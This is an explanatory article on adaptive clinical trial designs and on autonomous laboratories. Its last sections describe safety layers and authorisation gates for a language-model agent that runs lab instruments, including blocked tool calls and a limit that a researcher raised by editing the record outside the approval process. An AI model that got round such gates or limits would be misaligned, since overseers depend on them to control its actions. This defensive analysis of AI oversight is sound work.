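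Comparing the benefit of several doses requires more patients, which brings back the conflict between learning and treatment. An official at the US National Cancer Institute objected that the FDA's approach would put more patients into dose-finding groups for drugs that turn out to have little effect on cancer, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Those patients would benefit little at any dose, and a lower dose would do them less harm.

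The criticism is therefore strongest for drugs whose benefit keeps rising with the dose and whose early doses are far too low to plausibly work. For these drugs, starting with single-patient groups can spare many people a useless dose while only modestly increasing risk. For a drug whose benefit may stop rising beyond a certain dose, escalating faster mainly gets patients to toxic doses sooner.

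## Trials that shift patients towards the better treatment

After finding a tolerable dose, doctors still need to test whether the drug works. They usually assign patients at random to the new treatment or an existing one and compare the results. Randomisation makes it unlikely that one group starts out much healthier than the other. Most trials keep the odds fixed, typically at 50:50, so half the patients get the worse treatment even when the results already favour the other one.

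*Response-adaptive randomisation* changes patients' odds of being assigned to each treatment as a trial's results arrive. William Thompson proposed it in 1933, and it seems to have been the first adaptive trial design of any kind (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, *Response-Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, 2023). Machine-learning engineers widely use Thompson's rule, which they call Thompson sampling, but medical researchers seldom use it. *A practical review of response-adaptive randomization* (2026), which covers trials from 2015 to 2024, concludes that real-world use of response-adaptive randomisation is still limited.

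### One update of Thompson's rule

Under Thompson's rule, the probability that a patient gets the new treatment equals the current probability that the new treatment is better. Suppose a trial compares a standard treatment, A, with a new one, B, and each patient either recovers or does not. At the start, every recovery rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for both. After $s$ recoveries and $f$ failures on a treatment, Bayes' rule gives a belief about its recovery rate called a Beta distribution, whose mean is

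$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

Suppose one of three patients has recovered on A and two of three on B. The expected recovery rates are 40% and 60%, and the probability that B is better is 53/70, or 76%. The seventh patient therefore has a 76% chance of getting B. If that patient gets B and recovers, the eighth patient's chance of getting B rises to 83%. If that patient gets B and does not recover, it falls to 64%.

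These are large swings for so little evidence, since the two groups differ by a single recovery. Designers usually damp the rule. If $q$ is the probability that B is better, a common version assigns B with probability

$$\pi = \frac{q^c}{q^c + (1-q)^c}.$$

With $c = 1$ this is Thompson's rule, and with $c = 0$ the odds stay at 50:50. Thall and Wathen, who proposed the formula in 2007, suggested setting $c$ to 1/2, or letting it grow during the trial as $i/(2n)$ for patient $i$ of $n$. The table shows the chance of getting B under each version, with $n = 200$ in the last column.

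| Results so far | Thompson's rule | Damped, $c = 1/2$ | Damped, $c$ growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 of 3, B 2 of 3 | 76% | 64% | 50% |
| The next patient recovers on B | 83% | 69% | 51% |
| The next patient does not recover on B | 64% | 57% | 50% |

The growing version hardly reacts at first because early results are the least reliable. Designers can also keep the odds equal for the first group of patients, called a *burn-in*, or set a minimum probability of assigning each treatment. With ten times as many patients and the same recovery rates, the probability that B is better would be above 99%, and even the version with $c = 1/2$ would give B to more than 90% of new patients.

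### Maximising recoveries is a different problem

Thompson's rule does not maximise the number of patients who recover. If only one patient remained after the first six, that patient's expected chance of recovery would be 60% on B and 40% on A. The rule would still assign the patient to A 24% of the time, even though nobody would use the result.

Finding the assignments that produce the most recoveries is known as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines. Villar and Jacko, in *Bandit Procedures for Designing Patient-Centric Clinical Trials*, solve it with the same backward calculation as the Bellman equation. The solution depends on how many patients remain. Suppose doctors know that A cures 55% of patients and know nothing about B. The last patient should get A, because B's expected rate is only 50%. With two patients left, giving both A produces 1.10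 expected recoveries. Starting with B and continuing with it only if it works produces

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 0.55 = 1.108.$$

The first patient should therefore get the treatment that looks worse. Thompson's rule would assign B with 45% probability in both cases, no matter how many patients remained.

The exact bandit solution assigns treatments without randomness, except to break ties. A doctor who knows the results so far could predict the next assignment and hold back a very ill patient until the preferred treatment came up, and the groups would then no longer be comparable. Villar and Jacko also report that bandit designs have lower statistical power and can produce biased estimates. One modification, the forward-looking Gittins index, restores some randomness while still taking future patients into account.

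### Eleven infants on one treatment and one on the other

The best-known trial of this kind tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood. Bartlett and colleagues tried it in 1985 on newborns with severe lung failure. They expected about four in five of these infants to die with conventional care, so they wanted a design that would assign few infants to conventional care if ECMO worked.

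The trial used the *randomised play-the-winner* rule, which assigns each treatment as if by drawing a ball from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. Each survival adds a ball for the treatment the infant received, and each death adds one for the other treatment. The first infant got ECMO and survived, which raised the next infant's chance of getting ECMO to 2 in 3. The second got conventional care and died, which raised the chance to 3 in 4. The next ten infants all got ECMO and survived.

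Statisticians disagreed about how strong this evidence was. One measure is how often chance alone would produce a result this favourable to ECMO if the treatments were equally good. If the 11-to-1 split is taken as given, the chance that the only death would be the only infant in conventional care is 1 in 12, or 8%. Another method reruns the urn with the twelve outcomes kept in order, and all eleven survivors end up on ECMO in 5.1% of reruns. But among reruns that put exactly one infant on conventional care, the figure is 62%, because an early death on conventional care is the main way for the urn to produce such a lopsided split. Restricting the comparison to those reruns therefore discards most of the evidence.

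These calculations can't make up for having only one infant in the comparison group. The trial gave good evidence that infants like these usually survive on ECMO, but almost no evidence about how they would have done without it.

A second trial, in Boston, assigned infants to the two treatments at equal odds until four had died on one, and then gave everyone the other. In the randomised part, six of ten infants survived on conventional care, compared with all nine on ECMO. The next 20 infants got ECMO, and 19 survived. The survival rate on conventional care was three times what Bartlett's team had expected, an error they could hardly have found from their own trial. The evidence from the randomised part was still weak, because there was a 5.4% chance of a result this favourable to ECMO if the treatments were equally good.

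A British trial published in 1996 showed that ECMO saved lives, as Bartlett had thought. It randomised 185 infants with fixed equal odds, and 30 of the 93 assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional treatment. Many doctors were convinced only after a trial of this standard design. Robertson and colleagues report that the 1985 trial is still a leading argument against adaptive randomisation, and that the controversy discouraged its use for about 20 years. They object that play-the-winner is only one rule among many. A burn-in, which a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine used, would have prevented the 11-to-1 split.

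### What two-arm trials give up

Robertson and colleagues simulated trials in which the standard treatment works in 25% of patients and the new one in 35%. The table compares designs with 200 and 654 patients. A trial that assigns patients to either treatment with equal odds needs 654 patients for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The "wrong way" columns show the percentage of trials in which the worse treatment got more patients than the better one, by over a tenth of the trial's patients.

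| Design | Successes, 200 patients | Wrong way | Successes, 654 patients | Wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 60 | 6.9% | 196 | 0.5% |
| Thompson's rule | 65 | 13.7% | 220 | 4.2% |
| Damped, $c$ growing | 63 | 3.8% | 210 | 1.0% |
| Forward-looking Gittins index | 66 | 11.1% | 222 | 5.4% |
| Design that protects power | 61 | 0.3% | 199 | 0.0% |
| Everyone gets the better treatment | 70 | 0% | 229 | 0% |

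In the larger trial, Thompson's rule produces 24 more successes than equal odds. But in an unlucky trial it can get stuck on the worse treatment, as the best-intention dose-finding designs do. In earlier simulations by Thall and colleagues, the risk of giving substantially more patients the worse treatment was as high as 43% in some cases. Robertson and colleagues show that this risk depends heavily on the rule and on how much the treatments differ. In 200-patient trials where the new treatment works in more than about 40% of patients, all the adaptive rules they tested carry a lower risk than independent coin flips.

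The loss of power comes from the small group on the worse treatment. The variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{N_0} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{N_1},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates and $N_0$ and $N_1$ the numbers of patients. With 327 patients in each group, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points. Under Thompson's rule the average split is about 557 to 97, which raises the standard error to 4.8 points and lowers the power from 80% to about 54%. A real adaptive trial would do somewhat differently, because the split varies from one trial to the next.

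Equal odds do not always maximise power either. For a fixed number of patients, the best split, called *Neyman allocation*, puts more of them on the treatment with the more variable results. If the treatments work in 70% and 90% of patients, this means giving 60% of patients the worse one. Rosenberger and colleagues proposed a different target in 2001. They fixed the power and minimised the number of treatment failures, which leads to assigning the better treatment to a share

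$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{p_1}}{\sqrt{p_0}+\sqrt{p_1}}$$

of patients. In this example the share is 53%. The power-protecting design in the table aims for the same target, and it gains only three successes in 654 patients. Robertson and colleagues are therefore right that adaptive randomisation need not reduce power, but in a two-arm trial like this one, the designs that keep the power do little for the patients in the trial.

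### When patients change during the trial

Patients who join a trial in its second year may differ from those who joined in the first, or receive better general care. Such a change affects both groups equally if the odds of being assigned each treatment stay fixed, but if the odds shift during the trial, it can make two identical treatments look different.

Suppose 30% of the first 100 patients in a trial recover and 50% of the next 100, whichever treatment they get. The trial splits the first 100 equally between treatments A and B. B does slightly better by luck, so the trial assigns 80 of the next 100 to B and 20 to A. On average, 55 of the 130 patients on B recover, or 42%, compared with 25 of the 70 on A, or 36%. B appears better only because a larger share of its patients came later, when the recovery rate was higher.

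Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of this problem in 100-patient trials with an intended false-positive rate of 5%. When recovery rates rose by 24 percentage points during the trial, the false-positive rate reached almost 15% for the damped Thompson rule and almost 25% for the forward-looking Gittins index, but stayed just above 5% for the optimal target of Rosenberger and colleagues. The damped rule's rate was about 9% even when recovery rates stayed constant, because standard tests assume larger samples and groups closer in size.

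Statisticians can remove the effect of time by comparing patients only with others who joined in the same period. In the example, both treatments then have the same recovery rate in each half. The comparison is less precise, though, since 100 patients split 80 to 20 give only as much information about the difference as 64 split equally. Another correction is the *randomisation test*, which reruns the assignment rule with the outcomes fixed, as in the urn calculation for ECMO. It protects against unknown trends but can reduce power considerably. Statisticians can instead include the trend in their model, which works if they specify its shape correctly.

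Adaptive randomisation also biases estimates when nothing changes over time. If a treatment has bad luck early on, fewer patients get it afterwards, so its low average has less chance to recover. A treatment with good early luck gets more patients, who pull its average back towards the truth. Without early stopping, the bias in the estimated success rate $\hat{p}$ of a treatment given to $N$ patients is

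$$-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(N,\hat{p})}{\mathbb{E}(N)}.$$

The covariance is positive when better results lead the trial to assign more patients to a treatment, so the estimate is too low on average. The bias is usually small for rules that adapt gently. Statisticians can correct it by weighting each result by the inverse of the probability of that patient's assignment, though some correction methods require heavy computation.

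*A practical review of response-adaptive randomization* lists missing results among the main practical difficulties, along with repeated measurements and outcomes of different types. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations in which Bayesian rules assigned more patients to the treatment with missing data. Filling the gaps with average values largely removed this effect. In the simulations they review, late results had almost no effect on power when more than 60% of outcomes were available by the end of recruitment.

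### Why several treatments change the calculation

In a two-arm trial, moving patients to the better treatment shrinks the only comparison group. A trial with several new treatments can instead move patients from the ones that are failing. Suppose 500 patients are split equally between a standard treatment and four new ones, only one of which works. Each group gets 100 patients. If the trial instead drops the three useless treatments halfway and splits the remaining patients equally between the standard treatment and the one that works, each of those two groups ends up with 175. The comparison between them then has 75% more patients, with the same number enrolled in the trial overall.

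The example assumes that the trial correctly identifies the useless treatments halfway. Simulation results are mixed. Robertson and colleagues cite two comparisons in which Bayesian adaptive randomisation had higher power than designs that drop arms at planned stages, provided only one treatment worked. But in five-arm simulations by Wathen and Thall, several common adaptive rules were much less likely to select the superior treatments than assigning patients with equal odds. Protecting the comparison group seems to matter, because every other arm is judged against it.

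I-SPY 2, a long-running trial in early breast cancer, gives new drugs before surgery and adjusts the odds of receiving each drug separately for each tumour subtype. It measures success by complete response, which means no invasive cancer remains in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery. A drug "graduates" once its predicted chance of success in a later 300-patient trial reaches 85%. In results published in 2016, adding veliparib and carboplatin to standard chemotherapy raised the estimated rate of complete response in triple-negative cancer from 26% to 51%. Only 72 patients of all subtypes received the combination, and 44 formed the comparison group.

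A larger trial with fixed odds then tested carboplatin with and without veliparib in triple-negative cancer. Complete responses occurred in 53% of patients who got both drugs, 58% of those who got carboplatin without veliparib, and 31% of those who got neither. I-SPY 2 had found a combination that worked, but veliparib apparently contributed nothing. I-SPY 2 could not separate the two drugs' effects because it always gave them together, so changing the odds did not cause the mistake. The episode shows why a confirmatory trial is still necessary after a small adaptive one.

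REMAP-CAP tests several treatments at once in patients with severe pneumonia, and its design includes Bayesian adaptive randomisation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it compared two drugs that block an inflammatory signal, tocilizumab and sarilumab, with usual care in intensive-care patients. In results published in 2021, 28% of patients on tocilizumab and 22% on sarilumab had died in hospital, compared with 36% on usual care. For each drug, the probability that it was better than usual care exceeded the 99% that the trial required.

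This was an important result, but adaptive randomisation contributed little to it. The trial had 353 patients on tocilizumab, 48 on sarilumab and 402 on usual care, so the two drugs together had almost as many patients as the comparison group. Frequent analyses and a network of hospitals that was already recruiting probably did more to speed up the trial.

### Equipoise and the next patient

The usual justification for randomising patients is *equipoise*, genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Critics say that adaptive randomisation violates it, because once a trial gives the new treatment to 80% of patients, the assignment odds reflect a preference, and the other 20% get a treatment that the evidence suggests is worse.

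Defenders reply with a distinction that the philosopher Benjamin Freedman made in 1987. *Theoretical* equipoise is an individual investigator's uncertainty, which a little evidence can upset. *Clinical* equipoise is honest disagreement among experts, which can last long after one trial's results start to favour one treatment. Robertson and colleagues add that experts need not be evenly split. A 76% probability based on six patients would not convince the profession, so the trial can reasonably continue while giving the next patient somewhat better odds of receiving the treatment that seems better.

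The critics have a good answer to this. Evidence too weak to change medical practice is a poor reason to make the comparison less precise, and if the evidence is strong enough, the trial should stop and give everyone the better treatment. A trial with equal odds and planned early stopping meets both requirements. Thall and colleagues consider such designs preferable in most cases, on ethical as well as scientific grounds. But a patient who enrols just before the trial stops still has a 50% chance of getting a treatment that is probably worse, which matters a great deal to them if the disease is fatal.

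How much weight to give later patients depends partly on their number, which statisticians call the *patient horizon*. In the 654-patient example, a trial with a split as uneven as the average under Thompson's rule would need about 1,200 patients to restore 80% power, and about 180 of them would get the worse treatment. With equal odds, the trial would end after 654 patients, about 330 of whom would get the worse treatment, and the rest of the 1,200 could then have the better one. The uneven split therefore spares about 150 patients the worse treatment, which means about 15 more successes because the success rates differ by 10 percentage points.

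If nearly everyone with the disease joins the trial, few patients outside it are affected, and adaptive randomisation is better for patients. If only one in ten joins, the extra 550 or so participants take so long to recruit that about 5,000 patients outside the trial get the older treatment in the meantime, and about 500 fewer of them are treated successfully. These figures assume that doctors adopt the better treatment as soon as the trial ends, but the loss would still exceed the gain if only a small share of them did. The ethical case for adaptive randomisation is therefore much stronger for a rare childhood cancer than for heart disease, and Robertson and colleagues complain that trial designers almost never take this into account.

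Changing the odds during a trial also treats participants unequally. The first patient has a 50% chance of getting the better treatment and the last may have a 90% chance, so patients who can safely wait have a reason to enrol late. If those who wait are healthier, later participants will be healthier than earlier ones, which biases the trial's results.

These trials also make consent harder. Telling patients their current odds of getting each treatment would disclose interim results and could change who agrees to take part, but many patients would want to know those odds. A reasonable compromise is to explain that the odds will shift towards whichever treatment is doing better, without giving the current figures. In the Boston ECMO trial, doctors asked for consent only from parents whose infants had been assigned to ECMO, so the parents of infants on conventional care did not know about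 the choice. This spared them distress but denied them any say in a trial where four of the ten infants on conventional care died.

### Rules fixed before the first patient

Regulators accept adaptive trials only within limits that the investigators set in advance. In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, endorsed a draft guideline, which the FDA published as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The guideline requires sponsors of confirmatory trials to specify, before the trial begins, the possible adaptations, the number and timing of interim analyses, and the final statistical method. Otherwise a sponsor could look at the results and choose whichever change made the drug seem effective.

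*Stopping boundaries* address a similar problem. If investigators test for a difference five times at the usual 5% level and stop at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. One standard boundary brings it back to 5% by requiring a p-value below 1.6% at each of the five analyses. Others require very strong evidence early on and use a threshold close to 5% at the final analysis. E20 warns that stopping early also leaves less information about safety, which can be a reason to delay the first analysis. It generally recommends that rules for stopping a trial when the drug appears ineffective be non-binding, so that those monitoring the trial can consider side effects and other results.

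For complicated designs, no formula gives the false-positive rate, so statisticians simulate thousands of trials in which the treatments are equally good and count how many end with one treatment judged better. If too many do, they tighten the criteria and simulate again. The result applies only to the conditions they simulated. If they assumed that patients don't change over time, a design could pass this check and still give misleading results when they do. E20 therefore calls for simulations across the plausible range of assumptions and a comparison with a simpler design.

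An *independent data monitoring committee* sees the results by treatment group while the sponsor and the trial's doctors do not. Under adaptive randomisation, it must also keep the odds of getting each treatment confidential. Anyone who knew that the next patient had a 64% chance of getting B, and that $c$ was 1/2, could calculate the 76% probability that B is better. Doctors might then enrol different patients or lose interest in the trial. A more practical obstacle in Britain, according to Robertson and colleagues, is that the companies that run randomisation systems commonly charge for each new ratio as a change to the trial and pause recruitment while they make it.

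E20 does not forbid adaptive randomisation, but its tone is wary. It singles out changes over time as perhaps the most serious concern, and discourages rules without randomness, such as giving the next patient the same treatment after every success. It also points out that moving patients towards the more effective drug may leave too few on one that is slightly less effective but much safer. One remedy it describes is to change the odds only once or a few times. The statisticians test each stage separately and combine the results with weights chosen in advance, for example

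$$Z = w_1 Z_1 + w_2 Z_2, \qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1.$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ measure the difference between the treatments in each stage. The odds of being assigned to each treatment are constant within a stage, so a change in patients between stages no longer favours either treatment. Participants lose some benefit because the odds cannot change after every result.

Drug companies have welcomed the guideline's clarity but not all of its demands. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports their complaint that justifying an adaptive design seems to take more work than justifying a fixed one. Given how easily these designs can go wrong, the extra work seems reasonable for designs that change patients' odds of getting each treatment. It seems less reasonable for a single planned chance to stop early, which E20 itself acknowledges may add very little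 uncertainty. The guideline was not yet final after the council's June 2026 meeting. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* reports that the only guideline to reach that stage there was an annex on good clinical practice.

In January 2026, the FDA also published a draft on Bayesian methods in drug trials, which covers how sponsors should justify their starting belief and define success. The starting belief matters most when there are few patients. Suppose the investigators in the six-patient example had started with a belief equivalent to having already seen two patients recover on B. The same results would then give an 88% probability that B is better, instead of 76%, and Thompson's rule would give the next patient an 88% chance of receiving B. Bayesian analysis needs no special correction for changing assignment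 odds if its model is right, but, as with other methods, its results will be misleading if the model ignores changes in patients over time. E20 applies the same principles to Bayesian and frequentist statistics.

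## Autonomous laboratories

Researchers fix the rules of a clinical trial before the first patient enrolls because every choice affects someone's health. Most experiments in a self-driving laboratory affect only a few drops of liquid, so the software can change its plans after every result and accept many failures. But some experiments produce no usable result, and agents based on language models can now send instruments commands that could damage equipment or injure people.

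### One cycle of Bayesian optimisation

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature that gives the highest yield of a new compound. After a few runs, a Gaussian process, the kind of model that SafeOpt uses, predicts the yield at each untried temperature and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. One common version of Bayesian optimisation adds the standard deviation to the predicted yield to get an optimistic estimate, then tries the temperature with the highest estimate.

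| Temperature | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Optimistic yield | Chance that the run works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 62% | 3 | 65% | 95% |
| 100 °C | 58% | 10 | 68% | 80% |
| 120 °C | 50% | 20 | 70% | 40% |

Without the last column, the software would choose 120 °C. But the compound may break down at high temperatures before anyone can measure it, and nobody knows beforehand at what temperature this starts. This is a case of *unknown feasibility*, which means not knowing in advance whether an experiment can be carried out or measured. A failed synthesis uses up reagents and machine time without producing a yield, but it also shows that similar conditions are likely to fail.

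Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025), in *Anubis*, compared ways of using this information. They fit a second model, a classifier, which estimates the probability $P$ that an experiment will work. They then combine it with the optimistic yield $\alpha$. One method excludes every experiment whose $P$ is at or below a threshold. Another multiplies the two:

$$\alpha_c(x) = \alpha(x) \times \min\big[0.5,\; P(\text{feasible} \mid x)\big].$$

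With the cap of 0.5, the formula treats all experiments that will probably work as equally feasible. In the example, it therefore chooses 100 °C, as does a threshold of 50%, instead of 80 °C, where the yield is already known almost exactly. Hickman and colleagues added the cap because it kept the search from getting trapped among experiments that were almost certain to work. If the run at 100 °C fails, the classifier lowers its estimates for 100 and 120 °C, and the software will probably try 80 °C next.

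### How much the failures teach

Hickman and colleagues first tested the methods on artificial problems with two inputs, running each method 100 times with 100 experiments per run. On the four problems with continuous inputs, software that ignored its failures spent between 63% and 94% of its experiments on infeasible settings, because a failure left its yield model unchanged and it proposed the same settings again. The simple remedy of recording each failure as the worst result so far reduced this share to between 3% and 9%, but it also made the software avoid good settings close to the failures. A threshold of 50% raised the share to between 9% and 50% but usually led to better results.

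Two other tests were based on real chemistry. In one, the software searched 1,276 possible perovskites, crystals used in solar cells. Earlier calculations had found that only 111 were stable, and only seven of those had suitable electronic properties. The search ended when the software found one of the seven. In the other test, the software had to find the most potent of 270 possible cancer-drug molecules. Chemists had tried to make 96 of them and succeeded with 71, and a statistical model supplied the missing results. The table shows approximate numbers of experiments, calculated from the published averages.

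| Method | Perovskites: experiments | Perovskites: failures | Drug molecules: experiments | Drug molecules: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 174 | 156 | 136 | 36 |
| Ignore failures | 114 | 99 | 21 | 7 |
| Record failures as worst result | 54 | 43 | 32 | 8 |
| Threshold of 50% | 52 | 39 | 29 | 8 |
| Threshold of 80% | 74 | 58 | 44 | 9 |

In the perovskite test, the 50% threshold led to about 60 fewer failures than ignoring failed experiments did. Hickman and colleagues report about 180 fewer, but none of these methods needed that many experiments in total. They seem to have applied a 14% reduction in the failure rate to all 1,276 candidates. The classifier did little better than recording failures as the worst result, which needs no second model and led to only about four more failures.

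For laboratories where failures are very inconvenient, Hickman and colleagues recommend a threshold close to 80%. In the drug test, this threshold gave the lowest failure rate, 20%, compared with 33% when the search ignored failures. But the search took twice as long, so the total number of failures was slightly higher. The total matters more for a laboratory that has to repair an instrument after each failure, so these tests provide little reason for it to use such a strict threshold.

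All of these methods learn from failures, but none chooses an experiment to find out where failures begin. Hickman and colleagues suggest this as future work. They also assume that failures are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic", and leave dangerous experiments to safe optimisation methods.

### Why a blank result may not be a failed reaction

A blank result can mean that the robot missed the sample or that the reaction made no product. In the dye experiment by Liu and colleagues, two wells gave no usable data, and one of them contained the most Oxone, an oxidant. The well with half as much Oxone had produced some dye, so recording a yield of zero for the blank well would have suggested, without evidence, that too much Oxone ruins the reaction.

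The chemists could tell the difference because they had added the same amount of another substance, acetanilide, to every well. If the acetanilide signal is also missing, the problem lies in the handling or measurement, and the blank is not evidence about the dye. In later simulated campaigns, they instructed the agent to retry such a well once and then report it as unmeasurable rather than turn a missing value into a yield.

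Suppose a chemist thinks a reaction has an 80% chance of being possible, and that handling errors ruin one measurement in ten. After one blank result, the probability that the reaction is possible falls to 29%, but software that records the blank as an impossible experiment lowers it to zero. If a check shows that the sample never reached the instrument, the probability should stay at 80%. Without such a check, a second blank lowers the probability from 29% to 4% if the errors are independent, although a blocked needle could easily ruin both measurements.

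The mistake also affects similar experiments, because a classifier will rate them as likely to fail too. The software then avoids the experiments that could correct it, much as a dose-finding trial can settle on the wrong dose after a few misleading results. The Anubis tests did not cover this problem. Hickman and colleagues count equipment failures among the causes of infeasibility, but in their simulations an experiment that failed once would always fail again.

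Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, propose recording each trial as a valid positive, a valid negative, inconclusive, an execution failure or *censored* (only a range for the result is known). They also recommend recording the actual conditions. If a pump delivers 15 microlitres instead of the requested 20, the model should learn the result for 15. Finding out why a trial failed, for example by repeating a measurement, is also a probe, since it may take time, use up more of the sample or change it.

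### Letting data quality restrict the search

Bayesian optimisation usually needs each result as a single number, but many instruments produce a whole spectrum. Researchers therefore write a function that extracts a number, such as the position of the highest peak. *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments* (Harris, Vasudevan and Liu, 2024) gives an example of how that number can mislead. Two light-emitting materials had peaks at 415 and 418 nanometres, so the software treated them as nearly identical. But one spectrum had a lopsided peak and the other had a second peak at its shoulder, which pointed to different physics.

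The *Dual-GP* method adds a second Gaussian process that predicts the quality of the raw data at each setting. The score can come from a person or from comparing a spectrum with a good reference. The first model then selects experiments only where the second predicts a high enough score.

Harris and colleagues tested this on artificial spectra. In one test, a person rated each batch of nine spectra from 1 to 10 after every nine experiments. The spectra were distorted at settings between 0.3 and 0.6, and the second model excluded settings between 0.3 and 0.59. The first model estimated the underlying curve better with the bad data removed.

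Dual-GP was also tested in a simulated search based on data from an earlier experiment, in which a laser vaporised material to grow thin films. The software could try 200 of 50,625 combinations of pressure, temperature and two laser energies. An ordinary search that always chose the most uncertain setting did worse than random choice, because it kept sampling extreme settings where the films were poor. Dual-GP quickly produced a close match to the pattern treated as true, but that pattern was itself a model fitted to the earlier films. Another model, fitted to 108 spectra that a person had already ranked, stood in for the expert so that it could score films that nobody had made.

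Avoiding settings that give poor data can also exclude good materials. In the first artificial test, the spectra were noisy at settings from 0.7 to 1, and the second model steered the search away from them. The formula for the true curve gives a peak height of 0.88 at a setting of 1, but at most 0.83 at settings from 0 to 0.7. This did not matter in the test because the goal was to learn the curve, but a laboratory looking for the strongest signal would have missed it. When data are poor but the experiment itself is harmless, it may be better to improve the measurement before ruling out the setting.

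Human review also helped in a real laboratory campaign to grow barium titanate films on graphene, described in *Human-AI collaborative autonomous synthesis with pulsed laser deposition for remote epitaxy* (2025). In a joint review after the first stage, people and AI found an early outlier that had strongly skewed the model. The review also led to better methods for analysing the spectra. Because it took place between stages, researchers did not have to watch every experiment.

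### Valid commands that are dangerous

An optimiser of this kind can only choose among settings that people have given it. An agent based on a language model can write a whole procedure, which may be dangerous even if every command in it is valid. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". In its main example, an agent tells a robot to add all of a catalyst at once. The command is complete and the robot can follow it, but a simulation predicts that the reaction will reach 300 °C, more than the cooling system can handle. The system rejects the command, and the agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

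The framework puts several layers of protection between the agent and the equipment. People first define the laboratory's operating limits, such as maximum temperatures, chemicals that must be kept apart, and areas a robot arm must not enter. For each action, the system reserves the equipment, records its state and simulates the whole operation. It sends the command only if the simulation stays within these limits. Sensors monitor the action, and the system stops it if the results depart too far from the prediction. Afterwards, the system checks that the equipment has reached the intended state.

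The last layer is a *control barrier function*, which limits how quickly equipment can approach a danger. If $h$ is the remaining safety margin, the controller allows only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Suppose a reactor must stay below 80 °C and $\gamma$ is 0.1 per minute. At 70 °C the margin is 10 degrees, so the temperature may rise by at most 1 degree per minute. At 78 °C it may rise by only 0.2. If the agent asks for faster heating, the controller makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies the condition.

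This works only if the controller can still slow the process. If a reaction is heating itself by 5 degrees per minute and full cooling can offset only 4, no command will satisfy the condition once the margin is below 10 degrees. The system has to prevent this situation before the robot adds the catalyst. The framework's plan to undo failed actions, which it borrows from the way databases cancel half-finished transactions, has the same problem because a robot cannot remove a reagent that has already reacted.

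*Safe-SDL* does not measure how much these layers reduce accidents. It lists overheating, robot collisions, misidentified materials and lapses in biological containment as incidents in existing laboratories, but it gives no dates, places or totals from which to calculate a rate. It describes in more detail one scientific failure, in which an AI-directed synthesis made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. Adding a second kind of measurement reduced the risk of repeating this mistake.

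The framework would also give systems more autonomy after they have worked without incident, typically for hundreds of operations. Like a small drug trial, a clean record of this length provides little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Even 300 independent operations without an incident are consistent with a risk of up to about 1% per operation.

### An agent that works within approved limits

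In November 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a test of such checks on a real instrument. They used *authorisation gates*, checks outside the agent that a proposed action must pass before it is carried out. The agent chose which of the plate's 28 wells to measure with liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates the substances in a mixture and identifies them partly by mass.

Before the agent could start, a researcher had to approve the objective, how to score the results, the measurement method, the volume of each injection, the total number of injections and the permitted wells. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act, and could switch it off at any time. Within these limits, the agent did not need approval for each measurement. Every request went through the following checks:

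1. Software on the laboratory server checked the emergency stop, the agent's permission to act, the approved limits and the measurement method.
2. The laboratory's record system checked that the sample existed and belonged to a project the researcher could use. It then created a record for the measurement.
3. A program on the instrument's computer reserved the instrument and checked its list of approved methods, the space in its queue and the state of the instrument.
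4. After submission, the system checked whether the run had started properly.

If a request failed a check, the agent received an explanation and could change the request. During the campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, including calls to read data, analyse results and request measurements. The checks blocked or delayed 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
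| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent to act | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

One refusal enforced the researcher's authority, and the others prevented duplicate work and scheduling conflicts. These checks were useful because an agent stuck in a loop could have used up its injections. But the agent never requested an unapproved method or exceeded its budget, so the campaign did not show whether those limits would stop an agent that tried to break them. Nobody used the emergency stop either. It would have blocked new requests but could not have interrupted an injection already under way.

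The agent's longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It found that potassium permanganate at the highest strength produced the most dye. Three chemists agreed with its identification of the dye, and a separate analysis of the measurements confirmed that this condition produced the most.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to change an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record without going through the approval process. The researcher had wanted the change, and the campaign used only 20 injections. But anyone who can edit the record can also change the limit without approval. A system needs a proper way to amend its limits,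 or people will find ways around them.

The agent had to measure every well, so the campaign could not show how good it was at choosing among them. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the recorded data in 23 simulated campaigns, each limited to between 1 and 28 injections. The agent never identified the best well with one or two injections. It succeeded in two of three campaigns with four injections and in all 14 campaigns with eight or more.

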